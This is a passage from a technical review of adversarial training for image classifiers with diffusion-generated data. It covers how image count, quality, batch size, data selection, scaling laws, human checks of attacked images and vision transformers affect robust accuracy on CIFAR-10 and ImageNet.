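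The two tables are not directly comparable, because the longer runs used batches of 2,048 images and only 20% original images. With 20 million images and 400 epochs, robust accuracy was 63.69% with the large batches and 64.27% with the small ones. Training with the large batches makes a quarter as many weight updates per epoch, so some of the gain from longer training may come from making up the missing updates.

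A separate test of batch size gave the opposite result. With five million images, robust accuracy rose steadily from 63.90% with batches of 128 to 65.50% with batches of 2,048. However, batches of 512 scored 65.21% in this test, more than a point above the 64.05% in the table comparing numbers of images. Some other setting must have differed, perhaps the length of training. Large batches may help only when training is long enough.

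Three runs with the same batch size, mixing ratio and length give a cleaner test of the effect of the number of images. After 1,600 epochs, robust accuracy was 66.34% with five million images, each used about 13 times; 67.14% with 20 million, each used about three times; and 67.17% with 50 million, each used about once.

The 400-epoch runs fit the same pattern. Using each image 14 times instead of three was 0.7 points worse, and going below three uses made little difference. These results suggest that the number of images worth generating depends on the length of the run, and that a set is large enough if the network goes through it about three times. This is a rough rule, because it rests on a few single runs and the million images were filtered while the larger sets were not.

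### Image quality

Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing the number of sampling steps. With too few steps, the sampler strays from its path and produces worse images. They used class-conditional and unconditional versions of EDM, and the ordinary WRN-28-10 assigned pseudo-labels to the unconditional images. Each row of the table is for one million filtered images.

| Sampling steps | FID, conditional | Robust, conditional | FID, unconditional | Robust, unconditional |
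|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Within each version, robust accuracy follows FID closely. In the conditional version, even images generated in five steps, with an FID of 35.54, raised robust accuracy by more than three points over training without generated images. Lowering the FID to 2.48 added another five points, and lowering it further to 1.82 added half a point. The figures for five steps may be slightly off, because the paper reports lower accuracy under PGD-40 than under AutoAttack, which should be the harder test.

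FID alone does not determine how useful the images are. Conditional images with an FID of 2.48 gave higher robust accuracy than unconditional ones with an FID of 1.96. Wrong pseudo-labels probably explain only a small part of this difference. The filter keeps the images that the labeling classifier is most confident about, and in the DDPM experiments, even labeling with a classifier that was wrong about a quarter of test images lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points. Giving the generator a class may also improve the images in ways that FID does not measure.

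Another test gives a rough breakdown of EDM's advantage. Wang and colleagues sampled from an older unconditional diffusion model using EDM's method, which gave an FID of 2.98, close to DDPM's. A WRN-28-10 trained on these images reached 61.46%, compared with 60.73% for DDPM images in 2021. The difference of about 0.7 points can be attributed to the filter and other changes to the recipe. Moving to unconditional EDM added 1.0 points, and using the conditional version added 0.9. Better image quality, as measured by FID, therefore accounts for well under half of the 2.6-point gain at this scale.

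### The mixing ratio and the weight β

With a million EDM images, both clean and robust accuracy were highest when 30% of each batch came from the original training set. Training only on generated images was better than training only on original ones, as with DDPM. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* describes the choice of proportion as a trade-off. Original images are more realistic, but there are only 50,000 of them, so using a larger share means repeating them more often.

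The best share of original images should shrink as the number of generated images grows. Wang and colleagues compared original shares of 20% and 30% with five million generated images, at three combinations of batch size and training length. The 20% share did better each time, but by at most 0.2 points, so the exact ratio hardly matters in this range.

Repeating the original images does little harm when they are a small part of each batch. In the 2,400-epoch run, the network trained on every original image about 480 times, yet its final robust accuracy was within 0.01 points of its best. Gowal and colleagues saw a decline when training with extra photographs, but the original images made up half of every batch in their experiments.

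The TRADES weight β also matters less than it does on CIFAR-10 alone. Raising β from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12%. Raising it to 8 lowered clean accuracy to 90.25% without improving robustness. Someone who cares about clean accuracy could choose a β of 2 or 3 and lose at most about one point of robust accuracy. Label smoothing is worth keeping because it raised robust accuracy by 0.5 points and clean accuracy by 0.7.

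### Does augmentation still help?

Augmentations that had added two or three points on CIFAR-10 alone added nothing once the training set included a million EDM images. Wang and colleagues tested five of them on a WRN-28-10:

| Augmentation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop with flips | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Cutout | 91.25% | 63.30% |
| IDBH | 91.08% | 63.24% |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 63.12% |
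| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 62.86% |
| CutMix | 91.08% | 62.81% |

Cutout and IDBH are too close to pad-and-crop to call them worse. The half-point losses with AutoAugment and CutMix are larger than the usual variation between runs, so they are probably real. CutMix may have been at a disadvantage because it had worked best with weights averaged over about ten epochs, and here they are averaged over only two.

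Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues had reported in 2021 that CutMix and generated images complement each other. Their results with DDPM images are less of a contradiction than they seem:

| Network and attack | Robust, DDPM images | Robust, DDPM images and CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, ℓ∞ | 60.73% | 60.73% |
| WRN-70-16, ℓ∞ | 63.58% | 64.20% |
| WRN-28-10, ℓ2 | 77.37% | 78.69% |
| WRN-70-16, ℓ2 | 78.31% | 80.38% |

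Wang and colleagues tested CutMix only on the WRN-28-10 under the ℓ∞ attack, where it had not improved robust accuracy in 2021 either. In 2021 it did help the larger network, and it helped both networks under the ℓ2 attack, where the task seems to be easier. CutMix had shown the same pattern when combined with additional photographs. With DDPM images, CutMix also raised clean accuracy by more than a point in all four cases. This did not happen with EDM images, which had already raised clean accuracy above 91%, so there may have been less left to gain.

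Generated images can therefore largely replace augmentation, because both keep a network from memorizing its training images. When a run uses each generated image only 14 times, there is little memorization left to prevent, and a pasted patch mainly makes the image harder to learn. A network with spare capacity can learn the harder images and still benefit from their variety. But augmentation cannot replace generated images, since CutMix on the original images alone took a WRN-28-10 only to 57.50%.

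If this explanation is right, augmentation should still help when generated images are scarce. With 100,000 EDM images, robust accuracy fell five points after its peak, a drop that augmentation could prevent. Wang and colleagues compared augmentations only with a million images, where the drop had disappeared. They also kept pad-and-crop in their baseline, so their results give no reason to drop it.

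### Making the classes easier to tell apart

If some images are more useful than others, a smaller set could work as well as a large one. Researchers disagree about which images are more useful.

Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, argued for images whose classes are easy to distinguish. They started from the Gaussian model and imagined a generator that moves the class means from μ and −μ to cμ and −cμ, with the same amount of noise. If n labeled examples train the classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels, an expected robust error of at most 0.1% requires no more than about

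$$\tilde n=\frac{288}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{nd}$$

generated examples, under conditions on the noise and the number of dimensions d. For c = 1, this is the bound that Carmon and colleagues proved for unlabeled real data. Doubling the distance between the classes halves it.

This is because a larger c strengthens the signal in each example without adding noise. For a classifier that averages its examples, one generated example is about as useful as c² real ones. This matches a simulation with 100 coordinates, in which 10 generated examples with c = 1.5 gave 76.0% robust accuracy and 20 real examples gave 75.2%.

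However, the generator must move the classes apart along the direction of μ. In this model, that direction determines the most accurate linear classifier for unattacked data, so making the images requires information that would already give us that classifier. The theorem therefore describes ideal images but does not show that a generator trained on the same data can make them.

For real images, Ouyang and colleagues changed the sampling process by adding the gradient of a contrastive loss at each denoising step. The loss compares the features that a trained classifier extracts from the images in a batch. It pulls each image towards a chosen partner and pushes it away from the others. One version pushes each image hardest away from those that look similar but probably belong to another class.

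The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a WRN-28-10, averaged over three runs. DDIM is a faster way to sample from a DDPM.

| Images from | 50,000 images | 200,000 images | 1 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 56.29% | 57.83% | 59.85% |
| DDIM with guidance | 56.60% | 58.24% | 59.99% |
| DDPM | 56.30% | 58.28% | 59.03% |
| DDPM with guidance | 56.18% | 58.62% | 59.74% |

The guided images did worse in one of the six comparisons, although Ouyang and colleagues describe them as better at every size. Guidance changed the results by −0.1 to +0.7 points, and several of these changes are about as large as the variation between runs. Increasing the number of images from 50,000 to 200,000 added 1.5 to 2.4 points, so this kind of guidance is a poor replacement for a larger set.

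### Choosing images near the decision boundary

The opposite idea is to prefer images that are hard to classify, because they show where the boundary between two classes lies. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* tests several ways to find such images. The best one clusters the images by their features from the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, then measures how far each image is from the two nearest cluster centres. If the two distances are almost equal, the image probably lies near a boundary.

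Choosing only images near the boundary led to overfitting, so the method mixes them with others. When it selected 20% of the generated CIFAR-10 images, the best mix was 40% from near the boundary and 60% from elsewhere.

A WRN-28-10 reached 49.2% robust accuracy when trained without generated images and 58.4% when trained with a million DDPM images.

| Share of the images used | Random choice | Least confident predictions | Clusters |
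|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.6% | 50.7% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 57.2% |

At every subset size, choosing images by cluster was about three points better than choosing them at random. With 200,000 images chosen by cluster, the result was within 1.2 points of the result with the full set. The gap was smaller on SVHN, where 10% of the images gave 74.8% and all of them gave 75.2%.

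The method also saved time. Generating all the images and training on them took 61.0 hours on one graphics card, while generating them all and training on a selected 20% took 19.1 hours. Fine-tuning the diffusion model to produce images near the boundary meant that only 200,000 images were needed, which reduced the total to 15.7 hours and gave 57.4% robust accuracy.

Most of the saving comes from training for 100 epochs instead of 400. Training on the full set for 100 epochs reached 55.9%, 1.3 points below the selected images. But that run may have stopped partway through a learning-rate schedule meant for longer training. With a smoothly falling learning rate, the same test reached only 48.6%, which is consistent with the rate still being high at the end. A schedule planned for 100 epochs could narrow or close the gap.

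The generator and recipe can matter more than how the images are selected. Wang and colleagues reached 59.91% with 200,000 EDM images, more than this paper's result with a million DDPM images. Their filter also works in the opposite direction, keeping the images that a classifier is most confident about. They did not compare it with random selection, so it may have raised robustness, lowered it or had no effect.

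### Why hard images can do harm

In *PUMA*, Maroto and Frossard (2024) explained why hard images are both valuable and risky in adversarial training. They studied a linear classifier trained on labels from another linear classifier, the teacher. An example's margin is its distance from the teacher's decision boundary.

In ordinary training with plenty of data, discarding the examples with large margins makes the error fall exponentially as the training set grows, instead of in proportion to 1/n. This is because examples near the boundary give more information about its position. Under attack, this advantage disappears. If an example's margin is smaller than ε, the attack can push it across the true boundary while its label stays the same, so the classifier trains on a wrong label. Discarding large-margin examples makes these wrong labels a larger share of the training set.

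Discarding the hard examples avoids the wrong labels but also removes the most informative data. In the linear problem, discarding both the easy examples and those with a margin below ε restored the exponential improvement.

This solution did not work on CIFAR-10 when Maroto and Frossard trained a ResNet-18 with a million EDM images, using the recipe from Wang and colleagues. They judged an image's difficulty by how often an adversarially trained network had misclassified the image during its own training.

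| Images removed | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Random 22% | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| Hardest 12% | 86.05% | 58.40% |
| Easiest 22% | 88.87% | 57.40% |
| Easiest 22% and hardest 12% | 87.13% | 58.39% |
| Chosen by PUMA | 91.37% | 58.53% |

The PUMA method keeps the hard images but attacks them less strongly. It estimates each image's margin with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a network's prediction. It then removes the images with the largest margins and lowers the perturbation budget for those with the smallest. Clean accuracy rose by 3.5 points and robust accuracy stayed about the same.

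Most of that gain probably comes from the weaker attacks, because removing easy images by itself raised clean accuracy by only one point and lowered robust accuracy by more than one. Maroto and Frossard also measured robustness with the Carlini–Wagner attack instead of AutoAttack, which is stronger. Varying the budget during training could make a network more vulnerable to some attacks than others, so testing with AutoAttack might show a loss of robustness that their test missed.

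The length of training also affects which images are useful. During the first 100 to 150 epochs, removing the hardest images made the network more robust than removing the same number at random, but by the end of the 400 epochs it made the network less robust. The early result is hard to reconcile with the success of boundary images in runs of only 100 epochs. However, the two papers measure difficulty differently, one with an ordinary classifier and the other with an adversarially trained one, and an image that is hard for one network may be easy for the other.

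## How far can scaling up generated images go?

In 2024, a larger network and 300 million generated images raised the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained the network, predicted that further scaling would never take robust accuracy much beyond 90%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they based both results on a scaling law, a formula for predicting the outcome of a training run from its size. Their formula uses the number of parameters and the number and quality of the images.

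### The experiments

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Their images came from seven generator settings. Five used EDM, whose FID fell from 35.54 with five sampling steps to 14.26 with six, 6.79 with seven, 2.48 with ten and 1.82 with 20. The other two were PFGM++, a related type of generator (FID 1.76), and DG, which uses a discriminator to correct a diffusion model's sampling (FID 1.65).

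For four of the settings, they made 100 million images and trained on 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million of them. For the other three, they stopped at 30 million. They largely followed Wang and colleagues' recipe, but used no original images and showed the network almost every generated image only once. Using more images therefore always meant training for longer, unlike in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

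The study used 238 training runs and more than 10²² floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications, the usual measure of compute). For each run, Bartoldson and colleagues attacked the test images with PGD-40 and recorded the TRADES loss.

### A formula for the loss

The main formula splits this test loss into three parts:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size and shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to limited data and shrinks as D grows. E′ is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23 (this β is unrelated to the weight in TRADES).

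Image quality enters through the other two constants:

$$B'=9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28},\qquad E'=0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Poorer images have a higher FID, which raises the floor E′. It also lowers B′, so adding images reduces the loss by less. At an FID of 1.65, going from 10 million to 100 million images lowers the predicted loss by 0.076, or about 5.7 points of robust accuracy. At an FID of 6.79, the same increase adds only about 4.2 points, and the loss is higher at both sizes. The formula is unreliable for small sets. Below about 300,000 images, it predicts a lower loss for the poorer generator, but the smallest set in the experiments had five million.

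Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted A, B, E, α and β to the DG runs, then fitted the two FID exponents to runs with three of the EDM settings. The fitted formula also predicted the loss for PFGM++ and six-step EDM, which they had kept out of the fit. It did not work well when they included the five-step images. They also left out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images. These networks did worse than the formula predicts because they could not fit so much data, but including them changed the constants only slightly.

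### Dividing compute between the network and the images

An ordinary training step costs about as much as three forward passes, in which the network computes its output for an image. Adversarial training with TRADES costs about 27. The ten PGD steps take 20, one more gives the clean prediction that the attack needs, and the weight update takes six. For these Wide ResNets, the total comes to

$$C\approx 7822\,N D$$

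operations. The constant is so large partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

With C fixed, a network twice as large can train on only half as many images. At the best division, exchanging a little of one for the other leaves the loss unchanged, which requires αA/N^α = βB′/D^β. Solving for N and D gives

$$N^*=G\left(\frac{C}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\quad D^*=\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\quad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

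Since α and β are almost equal, both exponents are close to one-half. With 100 times as much compute, it is therefore best to make the network about ten times as large and use about ten times as many images. *Training compute-optimal large language models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla study, had found nearly the same rule for language models.

Poor images shift this choice towards larger networks. They lower B′, which raises G, so more of the compute goes into parameters rather than extra images, which would bring little benefit. Raising the FID from 1.65 to 6.79 makes the best network about 1.9 times as large and reduces the best number of images by a factor of 1.9.

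A second method, which doesn't assume a formula for the loss, gave a result in the same direction. Bartoldson and colleagues picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute and looked at how network size (N) and the number of images (D) changed. With PFGM++ images, N grew 3.6 times and D grew 2.7 times for each tenfold increase in compute. With five-step EDM images, the factors were 5.4 and 1.9.

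A third method allowed poor images to stop helping altogether:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\left(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}+E'$$

The constants here come from a separate fit that covered all seven settings. Adding images reduces B/D but doesn't change the quality term. With the published constants, the quality term becomes larger than B/D after roughly 300,000 images at an FID of 35.54, 30 million at 6.79, and a little over a billion at 1.65. Image quality would therefore eventually limit the gains from even the best generator in the study, but only with several times more images than anyone had used.

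### Testing the formula

According to all three methods, the network that Wang and colleagues used to set the 2023 record was too large for its training compute. It had 267 million parameters and trained on about 100 million images, counting repeats. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters can train on about 340 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained such a network, a WRN-82-8, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network. It also needs less than a third as much compute to classify an image.

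Their largest run trained a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million images drawn from 300 million unique ones. The model reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Both runs mixed in one original image for every seven generated ones, a smaller share of original images than Wang and colleagues used.

The table shows the main formula's results for the three runs, using an FID of 1.82 for the earlier record and 1.65 for the other two. The predicted accuracy comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' linear fit between loss and accuracy under PGD.

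| Run | Size term | Data term | Floor | Predicted, PGD | Measured, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record, 267M parameters | 0.064 | 0.107 | 0.567 | 70.5% | 70.69% |
| Same compute, 79M parameters | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.561 | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| Largest run, 366M parameters | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.7% | 73.71% |

In the earlier record, the data term is much larger than the size term, while in the 79-million-parameter run the two are almost equal. All three predictions are slightly too low, since AutoAttack usually gives about one point less than PGD. This is unsurprising, because the formula describes training without original images.

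The smaller network's success is encouraging because the network falls in the range that the fit excluded. But the result is a less clean test of how to divide compute than it seems. With image quality unchanged, the formula would predict a gain of only about 0.4 points from the smaller network and larger dataset. The rest of the 0.9-point gain probably comes from better and more varied images, or from chance, since each result is a single run.

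Another model was trained on 300 million generated images, each used once, and no original images. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy, above the earlier record. With only a million generated images, leaving out the originals had lowered robust accuracy, so the originals are evidently less necessary when generated images are good and plentiful.

Someone who plans to use a classifier heavily may prefer an even smaller network than the formula recommends. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the recommended network size and training on enough extra images to compensate takes only about 10% more training compute.

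### The predicted ceiling

The largest run used about seven times as much compute as the 79-million-parameter run and scored 2.1 points higher. The formula implies that such gains keep shrinking. Even with the best division of compute, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 370 times as much compute.

For perfect images (an FID of zero), the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that coming close to this level, which is also their estimate of human performance, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards of 2024. Under the formula, the best use of that compute is to train a network with nearly three trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images, and the network's predicted accuracy is still only 88.7%.

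The 90% figure assumes a perfect generator. With DG's images, the ceiling is about 84% under the main formula and about 79% under the third method's formula. Better generators could therefore matter more than larger networks once training runs become much bigger.

The exact ceiling is uncertain. For perfect images, the third method puts it at about 87% instead of 90%. The method that follows the best runs gives no ceiling, because its fitted loss curve keeps falling towards zero. For 10²⁵ operations and PFGM++ images, the three methods predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. The same line between loss and accuracy converts these to about 88%, 80% and 79%, although Bartoldson and colleagues call the methods' conclusions similar. The runs so far are too small to settle which curve is right, and these conversions extend the line well beyond any measured accuracy.

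All the runs used to fit the formula also shared the same network family, dataset and training method. A different architecture could change the constants and perhaps the floor. The formula is good evidence that scaling this recipe further takes a lot of compute, but weaker evidence that robustness has a particular limit.

### Images that no longer show their class

A ceiling below 100% could also come from the test itself. An attack may change an image so much that it no longer shows its labeled class, even though no pixel value has moved by more than 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues call such images invalid, but the benchmark still counts the original label as the right answer.

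To find out how common they are, the researchers took the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their 73.71% model. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) classified each image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unmodified versions.

On average, the people correctly identified about 64% of the attacked images. Their average accuracy was 25% lower than on the unmodified versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 identified 44% of the attacked images. If we assume that the people would also have recognized all 7,371 images on which the attack failed, their average accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%.

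An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. About 39% of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning that most of the participants and the network chose the same wrong class. In one case, a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object of the labeled class.

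Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The model's new score is probably too high. The study checked only the model's mistakes for invalid images, so removing them could only raise its score. Some of the attacked images that the model classified correctly may also be invalid.

The human figure is a rough estimate. It comes from only three colleagues, who knew the purpose of the study, and other people might do better or worse on pictures only 32 pixels wide. The colleagues also got more than a tenth of the unmodified images wrong, so about a third of their errors on the attacked images would probably have happened without an attack. The attack was aimed at the network, and one designed to fool people could lower their score further, so 90.46% does not measure how robust human vision is.

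Some of the agreement between the human score of 90.46% and the formula's ceiling is probably luck, because the human score depends on which network the attack targets and the ceiling moves by several points with the choice of formula. The match is therefore not strong confirmation of either number. Higher scores are still possible in principle, even with invalid images. A network could learn to answer "horse" for a picture that people see as a dog, but that would be a strange goal for a classifier.

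The evidence that invalid images exist is stronger than the estimate of how many there are. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that small ℓ2 perturbations to larger ImageNet pictures can fool people, especially if the attacked network is robust. A robust network relies more on features that people also use, so an attack has to change those features to succeed. Better adversarial training may therefore make the benchmark's attacked images harder for people to classify too.

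Attacks can also make images stop matching their labels during training. The horse that came to look like a dog already resembled one after the weaker ten-step attack used in training, but its label was still "horse". Maroto and Frossard had attacked such images less strongly. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing them from training instead, but did not test the idea.

### Other scaling studies

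A few months before the 2024 study, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They trained 320 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the model size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps and whether the training data included a million DDPM images. Among the best models at each level of compute, robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only about 61.4%.

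The main formula by Bartoldson and colleagues predicts that using ten times the compute of the 79-million-parameter run would add about three points. The difference from Debenedetti and colleagues' findings makes sense, because they never used more than a million generated images and put much of their extra compute into larger networks and stronger attacks on the same data. They also noted that robustness improved faster with compute when generated images were available.

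Their curve is also less precise because it comes from single runs. Their best model reached only 60.14%. When they tried to repeat a published DDPM result of 63.58% with the same settings, they got 59.92%, and they could not explain the gap after carefully checking their code. The gap is larger than the effect they measured for a tenfold increase in compute, so details of the training setup could easily distort the curve.

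Data and network size also need to grow together for certified robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studied networks whose output can never change by more than their input does, which makes it possible to certify their robustness. Training longer on a fixed dataset brought diminishing gains, and adding data without enlarging the network eventually did too.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) appears to favour network size much more strongly. Across a range of existing vision models, the attack success rate fell by about 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The study's abstract under another title, *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, reports a fall of only about 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data. But these tests used random noise, masks, inserted objects and style changes rather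 than a gradient-based search for the worst perturbation, so they are a poor guide to accuracy under AutoAttack.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best test so far of the reliance on Wide ResNets. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. The paper's model had 302 million parameters and used the 50 million EDM images from Wang and colleagues. It reached 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs. After 10,000, it reached 74.97% (74.94% in one of the paper's tables), with 95.76% clean accuracy.

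The transformer's 74.97% is more than a point above the largest Wide ResNet's result, even though the transformer is smaller and was trained on slightly poorer images, with a sixth as many unique ones. Both runs used about 500 million images in total, counting repeats. The transformer was trained on each generated image about eight times, and its final checkpoint was its best reported result, so repeating good images did not prevent progress. The constants of the 2024 formula evidently don't carry over to every architecture. But 74.97% is still well below the lowest predicted ceiling, so it isn't clear from this result whether a transformer would level off at the same point.

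The transformer does not appear in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, where the 73.71% model is still first. *MeanSparse* (2024) seemed to improve that model to 75.28% by suppressing small variations in its internal features after training. An attack adapted to this step lowered the figure to 73.10%, below the original model's 73.71%.

Newer research looks for gains that do not depend on scale alone. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses a diffusion model's internal features to train the classifier, and reports that this adds robustness with anywhere from zero to 50 million generated images. On ImageNet, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, increased both the number of generated images and the size of the network. The training loss began to oscillate and the network overfitted,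 so they had to change the training strategy. Large generated datasets had removed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, but they evidently do not always prevent it in larger experiments.

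## Do the gains carry over beyond CIFAR and convolutional networks?

Generated images also improve robustness on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In the clearest comparison, generated images added three to five percentage points of robust accuracy, about half as much as on CIFAR-10. They also help vision transformers and networks with provable robustness guarantees.

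### ImageNet

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained two networks on ImageNet with and without four million generated images. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer with 16×16-pixel patches. Both started from DINOv3 checkpoints, which were pretrained on a large collection of unlabeled photographs. Adversarial training then ran for 100 epochs at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

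The table shows averages over three runs, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. "Alignment" is an extra loss that uses the diffusion model's internal features. The last column shows results under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2, which the networks were not trained against.

| Network | Generated images | Alignment | Clean | Robust, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | no | no | 71.91% | 49.40% | 40.01% |
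| ConvNeXt-B | no | yes | 74.53% | 51.77% | 44.65% |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | no | 74.40% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | yes | 76.30% | 56.42% | 47.64% |
| ViT-B/16 | no | no | 73.75% | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | no | yes | 76.23% | 52.95% | 55.41% |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | no | 74.67% | 54.88% | 50.75% |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | yes | 76.86% | 55.53% | 55.81% |

Without alignment, the generated images added 4.9 points of ℓ∞ robust accuracy for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-B/16. Both gains are much larger than the variation between runs, which was less than half a point.

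The ImageNet gains are smaller than the ten points that Wang and colleagues gained on CIFAR-10, but they are close to what CIFAR-10 would suggest for this proportion of generated data. The four million generated images are only about three times the size of ImageNet's training set. On CIFAR-10, adding twice as many generated images as training images gained 4.5 points, and adding four times as many gained 5.5. A larger generated set might therefore improve the ImageNet result further.

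The starting checkpoint mattered at least as much as the generated images. A ViT-B/16 trained from scratch reached 48.06%, compared with 54.88% for one that started from DINOv3 and used generated images. The networks that started from DINOv3 had thus already benefited from photographs outside ImageNet, which may have reduced the gain from generated images.

Generated images raised the transformer's robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack used in training but lowered it by 2.5 points under the ℓ2 attack. A gain against the training attack therefore does not guarantee a gain against others, although ConvNeXt-B improved under both.

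The ImageNet study by Wu and colleagues reached 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but it used both a larger network and more generated images, so it is unclear how much the images contributed.

### Learning from a diffusion model's features

A diffusion model computes many intermediate features of a picture on the way to removing its noise. Huang, Chen and Lin used these features as a second source of guidance for the classifier, adding a term to the adversarial training loss:

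$$L_{\text{adv}}\;-\;\lambda\cdot\cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\,d(x_t)\big)$$

Here h(x + δ) is the classifier's internal features for the attacked image, taken just before its final layer, and d(x_t) is the diffusion model's features for the unattacked image with a little random noise added. The two sets of features differ in length and meaning, so a small network g learns to translate the classifier's features into the diffusion model's. The cosine is largest when the translated features point in the same direction as the diffusion model's. The classifier therefore learns to extract from an attacked image roughly what the diffusion model extracts from the original.

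The diffusion model stays fixed, and the weight λ is 1.2. The extra term lengthens training by about 4% on CIFAR and 13% on ImageNet. It adds no computation at test time, because the classifier then runs without g or the diffusion model.

On CIFAR-10, alignment raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million EDM images from 67.31% to 67.86%. With one million images, it raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%, about as much as doubling the number of epochs did. A WRN-34-10 trained without generated images gained more from alignment, from 55.27% to 57.71%. Generated images therefore seem to provide much of the same benefit as alignment on CIFAR-10.

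The overlap was smaller on ImageNet, at least for the convolutional network. Alignment added 2.4 points to ConvNeXt-B without generated images and 2.1 points with them. It added 1.3 and 0.7 points to ViT-B/16.

Features from other sources did not work as well. Huang and colleagues trained the same type of encoder to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, and aligning a WRN-28-10 with it gave 62.62%, worse than no alignment. On ImageNet, they tried aligning with features from DINOv3 and two other widely used pretrained models, but training collapsed within a few epochs even when λ was only 0.1. So although DINOv3 is a good starting point for a robust classifier, it is a poor target for this loss. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, raised the WRN-28-10 only from 63.35% to 63.60%.

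Images and alignment also change the classifier in different ways. Huang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which a WRN-28-10's features vary most on CIFAR-10. They then counted how many of these directions the final layer needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy:

| Training | Directions needed for clean accuracy | Directions giving the highest robust accuracy |
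|---|---|---|
| Original images | 14 | 9 |
| Original images, alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With generated images | 11 | 11 |
| With generated images, alignment | 15 | 23 |

Generated images slightly reduced the number of feature directions needed for clean accuracy, while alignment increased it. This could explain why combining the two helps. But the number of directions doesn't explain what makes the features robust, and the effect of generated images is small enough that it could differ in another run.

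### Vision transformers

A convolutional network has some assumptions about images built in, since it applies the same small filters at every position. A transformer has to learn more about the structure of images from data, so it should need more training images. Wu and colleagues based their CIFAR experiments on this reasoning, and their largest transformer reached 74.97% robust accuracy.

Their smaller model, ViT-B/2, uses patches of 2×2 pixels and has 85 million parameters. They trained it for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images in each batch, drawn from 50 million EDM images, and tested it with PGD-40:

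| Share of generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
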